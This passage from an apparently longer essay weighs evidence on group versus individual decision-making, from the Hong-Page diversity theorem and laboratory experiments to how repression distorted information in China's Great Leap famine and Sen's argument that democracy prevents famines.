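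Romaniega gives a small example that satisfies the theorem's conditions, with four possible solutions, *a* to *d*, and three agents. Each agent starts from one of the solutions and either improves on it or gets stuck.

| Start | Value | Agent 1 reaches | Agent 2 reaches | Agent 3 reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.25 | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* | 0.50 | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | 0.75 | *d* | *c* | *c* |
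| *d* | 1.00 | *d* | *d* | *d* |
| Average value reached | | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Agent 1 is the best alone, but when it starts from *a* or *b* it gets stuck at *b*, and a team of copies of Agent 1 would get stuck there too. Agents 2 and 3 are weaker, but they average 0.81 when they take turns. Agents 1 and 2 together always reach *d*.

Hong and Page assume that no agent ever makes a solution worse and that no agent finds the best solution from every starting point. They also assume that at least one agent can improve any solution except the best, and that one agent does better on average than all the others. If we draw a very large number of agents at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, and form a group of the top performers, they will all be copies of the best agent, which fails to find the best solution from some starting points. A random group of the same size, if it is large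 enough, will contain every kind of agent and will always find the best solution.

Hong and Page also ran simulations in which they placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent had a list of three jumps, such as 1, 4 and 11 places clockwise. It tried them in turn, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three helped. The next agent on the team then continued from there. With jumps of up to 20 places, there were 6,840 possible agents. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best agents averaged 93.5 and teams of ten random agents averaged 96.1. With jumps of up to 12 places, the averages were 92.6 and 94.5.

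### The dispute over the theorem

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have the same value, because an agent may then only swap one solution for another that is no better. Once that is fixed, the assumptions already imply that all the agents together succeed and that the best one alone sometimes fails. Thompson illustrated the role of copies by rolling a die to pick among six agents. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick every agent at least once. After ten thousand rolls, the best fifty picks will almost certainly be fifty copies of the same agent. This cannot happen in real hiring, because an employer can hire each applicant only once.

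This objection is sound. If there is only one of each agent in the table, the strongest pair includes Agent 1. Romaniega assumes no copies and proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity. But copies are a fair assumption for software, and running one AI model many times would produce something close to Thompson's fifty identical agents.

Thompson reproduced the simulation but attributed its result to randomness, which often improves algorithms. To test this, she built teams with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's own measure, and they did worse than a typical random team. Romaniega lists replies to Thompson by Kuehn (2017) and Singer (2019), and notes that they focus on the simulation.

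There is good reason to doubt Thompson's test, because it uses Hong and Page's measure of diversity, which is poor. The measure compares two agents' lists position by position, so an agent with jumps 5, 6 and 9 and another with jumps 9, 5 and 6 count as completely different, although they get stuck at exactly the same points. The teams Thompson prints suggest a simpler explanation, that the random team benefited from a greater variety of jumps. The ten best agents had only ten different jumps among them, and three of the ten used the same jumps in a different order. The ten random agents had nineteen of the twenty possible jumps. The random team therefore stopped only at a point higher than nineteen others, while the team of the best agents could stop at a point higher than ten.

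The advantage of diverse teams may not carry over to people, though. In one run that Hong and Page describe, the best agent scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so choosing random agents sacrificed very little ability. On a random landscape, an agent can't infer anything about neighboring points from the value of one point, which leaves little room for expertise. In later simulations with smoother landscapes, teams of the best performers did better than diverse teams, although enlarging the pool of search methods could restore the diverse teams' advantage. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models cannot reliably show when.

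The political theorist Hélène Landemore relies heavily on the theorem in her case for democracy. She argues that including more people brings more ways of thinking into a decision, which makes democratic decisions better as well as fairer. Romaniega objects that the theorem requires everyone to rank the possible solutions identically, whereas citizens disagree about which outcomes are better. He adds that if the theorem's assumptions held in politics, a large enough random group would always reach the correct answer unanimously. No parliament does this, so the assumptions must not hold for parliaments.

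The theorem is therefore weak evidence for democracy and equally weak evidence against a single controller of AI. The table does illustrate how a decision-maker who is better on average than everyone else can still get stuck where someone less able would not.

### Groups against individuals in the laboratory

Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, compared the same people deciding alone and together. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, suspected that economists were wrong to treat a central bank's committee as one person. He and John Morgan ran twenty sessions, each with five students, mostly from Princeton. The students set interest rates for a simulated economy over twenty periods, trying to keep unemployment near 5 percent and inflation near 2 percent. At some point in the first ten periods, a lasting change in demand pushed unemployment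 up or down, and the students had to notice it among random fluctuations.

Groups scored 88.3 out of 100 on average, and individuals 85.3. Groups' first change to the interest rate was in the wrong direction 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 15.7 percent for individuals. The groups' scores also varied about half as much, with a standard deviation of 4.7 against 10.1, so very poor results were probably much rarer. In a second experiment, students watched colored balls drawn from an electronic urn and guessed which color had become more common. Groups scored 86.8 with an error rate of 10.7 percent, and individuals scored 83.7 with an error rate of 15.7 percent. Groups did not need significantly more data before acting in either experiment, although Blinder and Morgan were fairly sure that groups took more time.

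These gains are much smaller than Condorcet's theorem predicts. Individuals chose correctly 84.3 percent of the time in both experiments, and a majority of five independent judges with that accuracy would be wrong only 3 percent of the time. The students in a group were often wrong together, as one would expect, since they all saw the same noisy data.

Some of the gain may also come from practice, because students always played alone before they played in a group. When Blinder and Morgan left out the first ten rounds of each kind of play in the urn game, the groups' scoring advantage shrank from 3.7 to 2.3 percent. But scores in that game fell each time the students went back to playing alone.

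Requiring unanimity instead of a majority made almost no difference to the scores. Once three or four students agreed, the others usually gave in at once. When members can talk and have no strong reason to hold out, formal voting rules may matter less than the screening model implies.

Blinder and Morgan did not measure diversity. Their students had the same goal and information, and differed only in how they judged that information. In a later experiment, *Leadership in Groups*, they found that groups of eight barely outperformed groups of four, as expected if members' errors were strongly correlated. Groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one.

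### What happens when people see one another's guesses

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, to estimate facts such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual guesses, or nothing. Diversity here means the spread of the guesses.

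Seeing other people's guesses greatly reduced the spread of the students' guesses but did not significantly change the group's error. The students became more confident, and the true value more often lay toward the edge of their range of guesses or outside it. Their agreement became less informative, but an official who consulted such a group might mistake it for accuracy. The students' individual guesses did improve on average, because by the error-and-variance identity, the average individual error must fall if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same.

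One surprising result in the data also favors relying on one person. The plain average of the first guesses was closer to the truth than an individual student's guess only 21.3 percent of the time, because a few enormous guesses pulled it upward. The average guess for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 inhabitants per square kilometer, when the true figure was 184. A student chosen at random would usually have done better, but might have been one of the few who were wildly wrong. The identity still holds, because those few make the average squared error of individuals even larger than the group's. Lorenz and colleagues got much better results from the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very large guesses and was closer to the truth than the individual guesses 77.1 percent of the time.

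Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, varied who could see whose guesses by randomly assigning people to a decentralized network, a centralized network in which one person had more influence than the others, or a control group. According to a summary in Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, exchanging guesses made group estimates more accurate in decentralized networks and less accurate in centralized ones. Exchange can help if the people furthest off revise the most. In the earlier example, if the person who guessed 140 moves to 125 and the others stay at 80 and 110, the average improves from 110 to 105. When everyone listens to one person, the average moves toward that person's guess, whether or not it is accurate.

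*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including those by Lorenz and colleagues and by Becker and colleagues. Centralized influence led to smaller errors when the first guesses included a few extremely large ones, and decentralized influence did when they did not. This is because giving extra weight to one person protects the average from a few absurd guesses, since that person is unlikely to have made one of them. This is an advantage of centralization, though a group could get similar protection by using its median guess. The advantage also depends on the central person being no more extreme than anyone else, which may not be true of people who win a struggle to lead a government.

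### Diversity in working teams

In *Making the Difference*, Scott Page argued that organizations with diverse employees often perform best, because people with different tools can achieve more together than the sum of what each contributes. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) tested the general claim in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, a meta-analysis of 2,638 estimates from 615 reports in many languages. They set out their main methods in advance.

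The average correlation between diversity and performance was 0.024, so diversity accounted for less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in performance. The correlation was 0.014 for demographic diversity (mostly gender and age), 0.020 for cognitive diversity (mostly level of education and type of degree), and 0.042 for job-related diversity (mostly length of service and function within the company). All three are statistically significant, but Wallrich and colleagues consider them too small to matter much.

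The correlations vary widely around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80 percent of true correlations lie between about −0.17 and 0.22. Correlations tended to be slightly higher for complex or creative work, and in countries where people are less inclined to defer to authority.

The meta-analysis suggests that the characteristics an organization can easily observe are poor guides to whether its members will make different mistakes. It doesn't refute Hong and Page, because people may have different degrees but search for solutions in the same way, or the reverse. It also compares teams with other teams, so it doesn't show whether teams do better than individuals. Blinder and Morgan's experiments are more relevant to that question.

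### A ruler with many advisers

Condorcet's theorem applies to a group's judgments whether or not its members hold power. A sole ruler who consulted a hundred independent advisers and always followed the majority would be right as often as a committee of the same people. Centralized government could therefore, in principle, be as accurate as a crowd.

The difficulty is keeping the advisers independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classic model in which each member of a group copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose the leader is a ruler who is right 60 percent of the time and has one vote alongside a hundred advisers, who are also right 60 percent of the time when they think for themselves. If the advisers never copy the ruler, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If each copies the ruler one time in ten, the majority is right about 90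 percent of the time, and if each copies one time in four, about 65 percent. If they copy half the time, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, the same as the ruler alone.

If advisers copy the ruler more than one time in six, each is more likely to be wrong than right when the ruler is wrong, and adding advisers only makes the ruler's mistake look better supported. Advisers who can lose their jobs or their lives by disagreeing have a strong reason to copy more often than that.

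## How bad news was lost in China's Great Leap famine

Advisers may repeat a superior's views even when nobody threatens them. The economist Canice Prendergast explained why in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), which models a worker whose supervisor has no objective measure of the work and must judge it by opinion. Agreeing with the supervisor's existing view makes the worker look competent, so the worker slants the report that way. Fan, Xiong and Zhou used this model in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (2016) to explain the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, the campaign Mao Zedong began in 1958 to industrialize China rapidly.

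In Prendergast's model, a rational supervisor expects yes-men to shade their reports and allows for it, so they do not fool the supervisor on average. But the supervisor still loses information. If provincial officials report, on average, twice the true harvest, and a minister halves every figure, the minister gets the national total roughly right but will demand too much grain from a province that reported triple its harvest and too little from one that reported accurately.

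### Fear and the dictator's dilemma

Violence gives people a much stronger reason to conform. The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in 1998 that the more a dictator threatens his subjects, the less they tell him what they think, and the more reason he has to feel insecure. He called this the dictator's dilemma. The Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu is a standard example. In December 1989, four days before his death, he addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled to support him and was visibly shocked when it jeered.

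Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, worked out when Wintrobe's conclusion holds, and published a final version in 2025. In their model, the ruler does not know whether he is popular. If he is, the public shows support. If he isn't, the public still shows support with probability *q*, which rises with repression. By Bayes' rule, if the ruler's prior chance of being popular is *p*, the chance that a show of support is genuine is

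*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The ruler can guarantee his survival by calling out the security forces, at a cost that falls as the regime becomes more repressive. The opposition sees the same show of support. It rebels if the forces stay in barracks and the chance that the ruler is unpopular is higher than *k*, its cost of rebelling.

Take *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.4. In a mild regime with *q* = 0.1, a show of support means an 81 percent chance that the ruler is popular, so the opposition doesn't rebel and he faces no dilemma. With *q* = 0.5, the chance is only 46 percent, so the opposition will rebel unless he uses force first. If the harm to him from using force would exceed 54 percent of the value he places on power, he does better to gamble on being popular, and he loses power more than half the time. With *q* = 0.9, the show of support raises the chance that he is popular only from 30 to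 32 percent, so he learns almost nothing from it. But if using force would do him little enough harm, he uses it and survives.

A partly rigged election can also help the ruler in the middle case. If he might lose the election, winning it persuades the opposition to stay at home, and his chance of survival rises from 46 to 77 percent.

Wintrobe was right that repression destroys information, but repression does not always make the dictator less safe. Gehlbach and colleagues, however, studied only what a ruler knows about his popularity. A ruler can use force as a substitute for knowing whether people are loyal, but not for knowing how much grain they have. He may therefore be quite secure while other people die because of what he does not know.

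### From record harvests to famine

In 1956, two years before the Leap, Mao's colleagues could still argue with him. Zhou Enlai, the premier, debated the pace of industrialization with him and urged caution, a view shared by Chen Yun, a fellow economic planner. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the Communist Party, received far more than he expected, and turned on the critics in the Anti-rightist Campaign. By the end of the campaign in 1958, the party had branded nearly half a million people "rightists", according to *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025). Mao then forced Zhou and Chen to confess to excessive caution, and the party ousted provincial leaders who had shared their view. In the screening model's terms, his colleagues had become advisers he could overrule.

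Officials now competed to report extraordinary harvests. On June 8, 1958, village officials in Henan province announced a wheat yield of about 15 tons per hectare. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming a rice yield of about 450 tons per hectare. The true average for all grain that year was about 1.6 tons. The Chinese press called these records "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite.

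The leaders acted on these reports. They worried about what to do with the surplus, and Mao proposed sowing less grain to rest the soil. The area sown fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. About 41 million people, a fifth of the agricultural workforce, had already left farming for steelmaking and other work. The government also exported more grain to pay for machinery.

The harvest then fell, partly because so many workers had left and partly because the new communes gave those who stayed little reason to work hard. The state still took 39.7 percent of the grain crop in the 1959–60 season, according to *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, Bernstein's (2013) review of a collection of archival documents. Before the Leap, the state had typically taken just under 30 percent. The table gives Fan and colleagues' figures for what followed.

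| Year | Grain harvest | Net grain exports (million tons) | Estimated famine deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Rose | 2.7 | About 1 |
| 1959 | Fell 15% | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 1960 | Fell more than 15% | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| 1961 | Began to recover | −4.5 | 2.1 |

The state had closed the private markets, so peasants could not buy grain, and officials stopped them from moving elsewhere. They depended on communal kitchens, many of which ran out of food in early 1960. Deaths peaked that spring. The net grain exports of 1959 and 1960 could have fed about 41 million people for a year at the official minimum ration for an urban adult, which was 165 kilograms a year. State granaries held another 16.5 million tons in 1960.

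Relief came only in 1961, when the government imported grain, took less from the provinces and sent millions of workers back to their villages. The countryside had less grain per person that year than in 1959 or 1960, but deaths fell by almost four fifths. This suggests that earlier relief could have saved many people.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, give a range of 16.5 to 45 million for the famine's death toll. Ó Gráda (2011), in *Great Leap into Famine*, puts the range among specialist demographers at 18 to 32.5 million. He rejects the historian Frank Dikötter's figure of 45 million because Dikötter added half to an existing estimate based on discrepancies between archives and local gazetteers. Dikötter also assumed a normal death rate of 10 per thousand a year, which Ó Gráda thinks is implausibly low. In a country of about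 650 million people, raising that rate by 5 per thousand would remove almost 10 million excess deaths from the estimate over three years.

### What the provinces knew

Fan and colleagues compared the grain harvests that 22 provinces reported for 1958 with later corrected figures. Every province had exaggerated. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13.4 percent. Hunan overstated its harvest by 83 percent, Sichuan by 100 percent, Henan by 177 percent and Shandong by 308 percent, reporting 50 million tons when it had grown about 12 million.

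The leaders knew that officials were exaggerating, but not how much. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, told Mao that the national harvest would be 425 million tons after allowing for exaggeration, and 375 million at worst. The true figure was about 200 million. Twenty-two provinces had reported 417 million tons but grown 186 million, so Tan would have had to cut their figures by 55 percent to get the total right. Applying that cut to every province would still have put Jilin's harvest at half its true size and Shandong's at almost double.

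This is an extreme case of correlated errors. The central government had many sources, but all of them wanted to please the same man, so their errors did not cancel out. Competition among the provinces made the errors larger, because each province had to match the others' claims.

Beijing had few other ways to find out. With the markets closed, rising prices could not signal a shortage. The newspapers were full of "sputniks", as inflated claims of record harvests were called, and local officials staged what visiting leaders saw. The National Bureau of Statistics had no local offices of its own. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders but to keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked for them later, so some of the missing information existed on paper.

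Because nobody recorded what each level of government knew, Fan and colleagues tried to infer it from what each level did with grain. The central government decided how much grain to move between provinces. From 1958, provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to hungry villages. If Beijing knew where the famine was worst, it should have taken less grain from those provinces, and provincial officials should have sold more back if they knew.

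The study covers 1954 to 1966 and measures the famine's severity by the fall in the harvest, the official death rate, the number of people in the 1990 census born in each year, and child deaths in a 1988 survey of about 460,000 women. The regressions control for lasting differences between provinces and for changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

In 1954, when floods ruined crops along the Yangtze, provinces sent out about 28 tons less grain than usual for every 100 tons their harvests fell short of normal. They made a similar reduction in 1956, another flood year, but not in 1959 or 1960. The reduction returned in 1961, at about 12 tons. Provincial officials, by contrast, sold back about 15 extra tons for every 100-ton shortfall in 1959, and 11 tons in 1960. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine roughly two years before Beijing acted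 on it.

The extra grain was far too little. One suggested explanation is that officials could not release more without exposing their own lies. Li Xiannian, a vice premier at the time, later said that local officials commonly drew on the granaries without telling Beijing. The 1958 reform had made this easier by giving provinces more control over their own grain. Mao had concentrated political power while decentralizing grain administration, so officials had more to hide and could hide it more easily.

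The evidence that provincial officials knew about the shortages is fairly convincing. The evidence that Beijing did not know is weaker, because it assumes that Beijing would have helped if it had known. Fan and colleagues point out that Beijing did help after the floods, but a government may treat a flood differently from the failure of its leader's favorite policy. They also found that provinces with more deaths in 1959 sent out more grain, but taking the grain could have caused the deaths. Their results for falling harvests are less open to this objection. They circulated the study as a working paper in 2016 and marked it as preliminary.

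### Quotas fixed before the harvest

Meng and colleagues argue that much of the famine would have happened even if nobody had lied. They calculated that after the state had taken its share, the countryside still had almost three times the food people needed to avoid mass death, so the food must have been very unevenly distributed. They also found that death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per person, which was not true in other years.

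They argue that this happened because the state set quotas in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from more productive regions. Suppose planners expect one region to grow 400 kilograms of grain per person and another to grow 250, and want to leave 200 in each. They set quotas of 200 and 50. If both harvests are 20 percent smaller than expected, the regions grow 320 and 200 kilograms, and keep 120 and 150 after meeting their quotas. The region that grows more grain is left with less to eat, even though nobody falsified the planners' figures.

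In a rough calculation, Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43 percent of the deaths to this mechanism. To guard against false harvest reports, they estimated production from weather, soil and other data that officials were less likely to have manipulated. They blame the inflexibility partly on political tensions and partly on a weak state that could not collect and act on new information quickly.

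Other evidence suggests that food was scarcer. He and Wu's county figures show that during the famine the countryside kept, on average, less than 165 kilograms of grain per person a year, barely enough to prevent hunger. Ó Gráda warns that the official harvest figures may still be too high. Ó Gráda also found that the famine was worst in the poorest regions and in those where the harvest fell most, and that these two factors explain about half of the regional differences in deaths. This does not directly contradict Meng and colleagues, because a region can grow plenty of grain and still be poor. But China was one of the poorest countries in the world in 1957, and the same mistakes would probably have killed fewer people in a richer one.

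Fan and colleagues object that procurement was not normally so rigid. After the floods of 1954, the state cut Hubei province's quota from 1.95 to 1.5 million tons and sent it 0.45 million tons of grain. They conclude that quotas failed to adjust in 1959 and 1960 because Beijing did not know about the bad harvests. Both accounts could be right if quotas adjusted only when bad news was safe to report. Officials could safely report a flood because nobody would blame them or Mao for it, but reporting a poor harvest in the middle of the Leap meant admitting that they had lied or that Mao was wrong.

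The errors also built on one another. *China's Great Leap* by An, Li and Yang (2001) explains that peasants who had too little to eat could not work as hard, so taking too much grain after one harvest reduced the next. It attributes about 80 percent of the fall in grain output to this policy and the movement of workers and other resources out of farming. A later version, *The Great Leap Forward* by Li and Yang (2005), puts the two policies' combined share at 61 percent, so the exact figure depends on the method. The earlier version attributes another 16 percent to bad weather, which the Chinese government long blamed for the whole disaster. These are shares of the fall in grain output, so they cannot be added to Meng and colleagues' percentages of deaths.

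### Officials' fears and ambitions

He and Wu tested whether fear made officials exaggerate, using counts of how many people were purged in the Anti-rightist Campaign in 1,389 counties. Many of those purged were local officials, and people were often labeled rightists for criticizing the state's grain policy. The officials who remained had good reason to show enthusiasm for the Leap.

In counties with more purge victims, officials were more likely to have a record yield reported in *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, and to take so much grain that villages were left with less than 165 kilograms per person. More people also died in these counties. An increase from 55 to 226 victims in a county raised the chance of taking too much grain by 11 percentage points and the yearly death rate during the Leap from about 26 to 28 per thousand. Two campaigns of repression in the early 1950s, which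 were not about grain policy, had no such effect.

He and Wu also compared counties on either side of the front line in the civil war of the late 1940s. Counties that the Communists captured later had more purge victims in 1957 and more deaths in 1960. This comparison isolates the effect of the purge only if late capture did not affect the famine in any other way, which is doubtful because officials in those counties may have felt more pressure to prove their loyalty regardless of the purge. Still, both methods link the purge to more deaths. The estimated effect is modest compared with the size of the famine, partly because a comparison of counties cannot measure the fear that officials everywhere shared.

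Ambition could have had a similar effect. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee with those whose leaders were alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. It reported that alternates took more grain and that political rank explained almost 17 percent of the excess death rate. Researchers have often cited this result, but it is no longer safe to use. In 2023 the American Political Science Review, which published the paper, warned that possible errors made its core findings unreliable and that the original data were unavailable.

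Kung (2014, *The Emperor Strikes Back*) returned to the question by comparing alternates and full members who ranked close to the dividing line. He found a procurement gap between them three times as large as the average gap between the two groups. This offers some support for the idea, but Kung also co-wrote the original study, and his later result does not make the earlier estimate reliable.

### Warnings that reached the top

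News of hunger reached Beijing, sometimes early. In April 1958 the party's central office circulated a summary of telephone reports that described food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions. In one county in Gansu, 795 people had died. That October Mao expressed concern about 40,000 deaths in Yunnan. According to Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006), Mao condemned the overwork and starvation in late 1958 and recognized that political pressure on officials was a major cause. He would not abandon the Leap, but he demanded that officials deal with the abuses.

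Some historians think Mao knew millions would die and accepted it. Their best-known evidence is his remark at a party conference in March 1959 that, when food ran short, it was better to "let half the people die" and feed the rest properly. Bernstein reads this as hyperbole, because soon afterward Mao worried about 25 million people at risk of starvation. But subordinates could not be sure he was exaggerating. A poster soon appeared in Shandong accusing him of ordering half the population to starve, and Bernstein thinks the remark may have encouraged officials to collect grain whatever the consequences.

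In July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, gave Mao a long letter criticizing the Leap and the widespread false reporting of yields. The letter did not mention famine, as Fan and colleagues note, but in it Peng told Mao that he could not trust the figures on which his policies depended. Mao purged Peng and began a new campaign against rightists. The party labeled 3.65 million officials as rightists in 1959 and 1960, and later acknowledged that it had mislabeled 70 percent of them.

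After Lushan, hiding bad news became much more important to local officials. In Guizhou, a county party secretary ordered the police to withhold 100 letters. One was from a propaganda official, who wrote to Mao about exaggerated harvests and mass starvation. The secretary's men humiliated the official in public and sent him to hard labor. In one Sichuan county, villagers walked to other counties to mail their complaints. Some local officials did tell Beijing about grain shortages in 1959, and Beijing told them to find their own solutions. A few months later they replied that the problem was under control, although it had become worse.

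The leaders also blamed any shortage on peasants hiding grain. When a county missed its quota, higher officials took this as evidence of hoarding and beat their subordinates until the subordinates agreed to find more. The subordinates did the same to villagers. Once people believed grain was being hidden, they no longer saw an empty granary as evidence of a bad harvest.

Mao seems to have grasped the scale of the disaster only in October 1960, when he received a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where more than a million people had died from hunger and violence. He sent colleagues to investigate and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second most powerful leader, learned how bad things were by spending time in his home province in early 1961, though he and the others could have made these trips two years earlier.

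Fan and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that Mao did not knowingly accept the famine. Peasants were the party's main supporters, famines had helped bring down earlier dynasties, and he reversed most of his policies once he understood what had happened. This is good evidence that he did not want millions of people to die, but it doesn't show that he lacked warning. Bernstein argues that Mao had learned enough in 1958 to foresee the harm a second Leap would do, and that he "wilfully ignored" the lesson. Ó Gráda finds it plausible that the leadership took a long time to understand the scale of the famine. In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, Bramall (2011) uses county data to dispute the view that responsibility lies squarely with Mao and the party leadership, though he agrees that their zeal contributed significantly to the deaths.

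These accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate what Mao knew before Lushan from what he knew afterward. In July 1959 he had evidence of hunger, false reporting and the pressure that produced it, and he rejected a warning from a senior colleague. The following winter he probably did not know how many people were dying, largely because he had made it dangerous to tell him.

The distinction also matters for what might have prevented the famine. An independent statistical service or a free press could have supplied the missing figures, and Amartya Sen's argument that a free press and elections prevent famines rests partly on this. But better figures would not have helped if Mao had rejected them as he rejected Peng's letter. In that case, someone would have needed the power to overrule him. Even a well-informed government that wanted to help would have had to base its quotas on the grain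 actually harvested.

The state still had time to lower its grain quotas after Lushan. Peng wrote his letter in July 1959, and the state collected most of its grain around November. But it took at least 10 percent more grain than the year before.

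## Famines under autocracies and democracies

Mao heard too little about the famine, and nobody could make him act on what he did hear. The economist Amartya Sen argues that democracy remedies both problems. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he wrote that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press.

### Sen's claim

*Freedom Favors Development* (Sen, 1996) gives two reasons why democracy should help prevent famines. The first is that rulers do not starve in famines, and without elections, opposition parties or public criticism, they suffer no political consequences either. Democracy gives them a political reason to prevent famine. The second is information. Journalists in a democracy have an incentive to report facts that embarrass the government, so a free press gives early warning of the effects of droughts and floods.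 Sen points out that Mao came to accept the second reason. In 1962 he told 7,000 party officials that without democracy the leaders could not understand what was happening below them, but he ignored the incentives that democracy gives to leaders.

A free press may help prevent famine even without elections. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) gives the example of undemocratic Nigeria in 1973–74, where fairly free newspapers helped bring relief to the drought-stricken north. The evidence is thin, consisting mainly of a passage in a Nigerian newspaper praising the press. Stronger evidence comes from the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, who compared Indian states between 1958 and 1992 and found that where the news media were more developed, governments did more to protect people in a crisis. All these states held elections, so the difference suggests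 that the press has an effect of its own.

Sen's best-known comparison covers four African countries. Between 1979–81 and 1983–84, food production fell by 38 percent in Zimbabwe and 17 percent in Botswana, and neither had a famine. Sudan and Ethiopia had major famines, although their food production fell by only 11 or 12 percent. Sen credits the opposition and the relatively uncensored press in Zimbabwe and Botswana, which would have criticized their governments severely for doing nothing. But four countries are a small sample, and Ethiopia was also fighting a civil war.

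He also relies on India, which had famines under British rule until 1943 and, by his account, none after independence in 1947. But the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), Alex de Waal's comparison of famines with freedom of expression, lists five famines in India since 1899: 1899–1901, 1906, 1943, 1966–67 and 1973. By this list, India went 37 years without a famine under colonial rule, then had two in its first 26 years of independence. The death tolls fit Sen's argument much better than the dates do, because the 1943 famine killed about 3 million people and the two later ones killed far fewer.

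It helps to separate a strong and a weak version of the claim that democracy prevents famine. The strong version is that functioning democracies never have famines. One clear exception would refute it, but it risks becoming true by definition if every democracy that has a famine is then judged not to have been "functioning." The weak version is that democracies have fewer famines or lose fewer people in them.

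### Why an elected government might do nothing

Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, argue that any government, elected or not, can have good political reasons to let people starve. A government that does nothing loses the support of the victims and of anyone who cares strongly about them. But relief requires money or food, and the people who pay for it through taxes or higher food prices may withdraw their support instead.

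Suppose a famine threatens 5 percent of voters. If the government does nothing, it loses all of them and the 4 percent of unaffected voters who are appalled, for a total of 8.8 percent of the electorate. If it pays for relief, it keeps those votes but loses the 12 percent of unaffected voters who object to the expense, or 11.4 percent of the electorate. It therefore loses fewer votes by doing nothing. If 10 percent of unaffected voters were appalled, it would lose 14.5 percent of the electorate by doing nothing, and would do better to act. It would also do better to act if the famine threatened 20 percent of voters, or if foreign donors paid for all the relief.

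An autocrat faces the same choice but depends mainly on a small elite. Members of the elite rarely starve, though some may own farms or shops in the affected region. The autocrat can compensate those few people and leave everyone else hungry. An elected government needs the support of too many people to do this, so once it acts, it tends to use measures that reach all the victims. In North Korea in the 1990s, much foreign food aid ended up with officials and the army, while regions that mattered little to the regime got none. Estimates of the famine's death toll range from 600,000 to 3.5 million.

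Sen's position is closer to this than his famous sentence suggests. He acknowledges that a famine rarely affects more than 5 percent of a population, and at most 10 percent, so the victims are too few to protect themselves by voting. They depend on public discussion to make other people care. He adds that this may fail when the majority feels little sympathy for a minority, citing India's indifference to abuses in Kashmir. How often other voters care enough is still disputed.

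### Tests across countries

Plümper and Neumayer tested their argument on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000. They took most of their death tolls from an international disaster database and found famine deaths in only 35 of about 2,400 country-years (one country in one year).

| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Famines with recorded deaths | 9 | 26 |
| Average deaths | 43,000 | 82,000 |
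| Deadliest famine | Sudan 1988 (250,000) | Bangladesh 1974 (1.5 million) |
| Average without the deadliest | About 17,000 | About 25,000 |

The averages depend heavily on two famines. Without them, the gap between democracies and autocracies shrinks from 39,000 deaths to about 8,000. Democracies made up slightly less than a third of the countries and had about a quarter of the famines, so they were not much less likely than autocracies to have one. However, most of the 35 famines killed fewer than 1,000 people, and Sen might not call those substantial. The sample also leaves out North Korea for lack of data, which makes autocracies look better than they were.

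Raw averages don't account for wealth or war, so Plümper and Neumayer also ran a regression designed for data that are mostly zeros. It uses rainfall and water supplies to estimate which countries are unlikely to have any famine deaths, and separately estimates the number of deaths in the rest. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of political rights was associated with about 54 percent fewer deaths, after adjusting for income, population, civil war, food aid and the share of people affected. One step up on a four-level scale of civil war intensity multiplied the expected deaths by almost five, enough to offset two additional points of political rights.

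Food aid saved more lives when a larger share of the population needed help, and this effect was about four times as strong in democracies. But the regression predicts heavy mortality in a democracy that receives no food aid. These results support the weak version of Sen's claim and count against the strong one. Support for the weak version is somewhat fragile, because the direct effect of democracy fell just short of statistical significance when Plümper and Neumayer combined a different measure of democracy with a simpler model.

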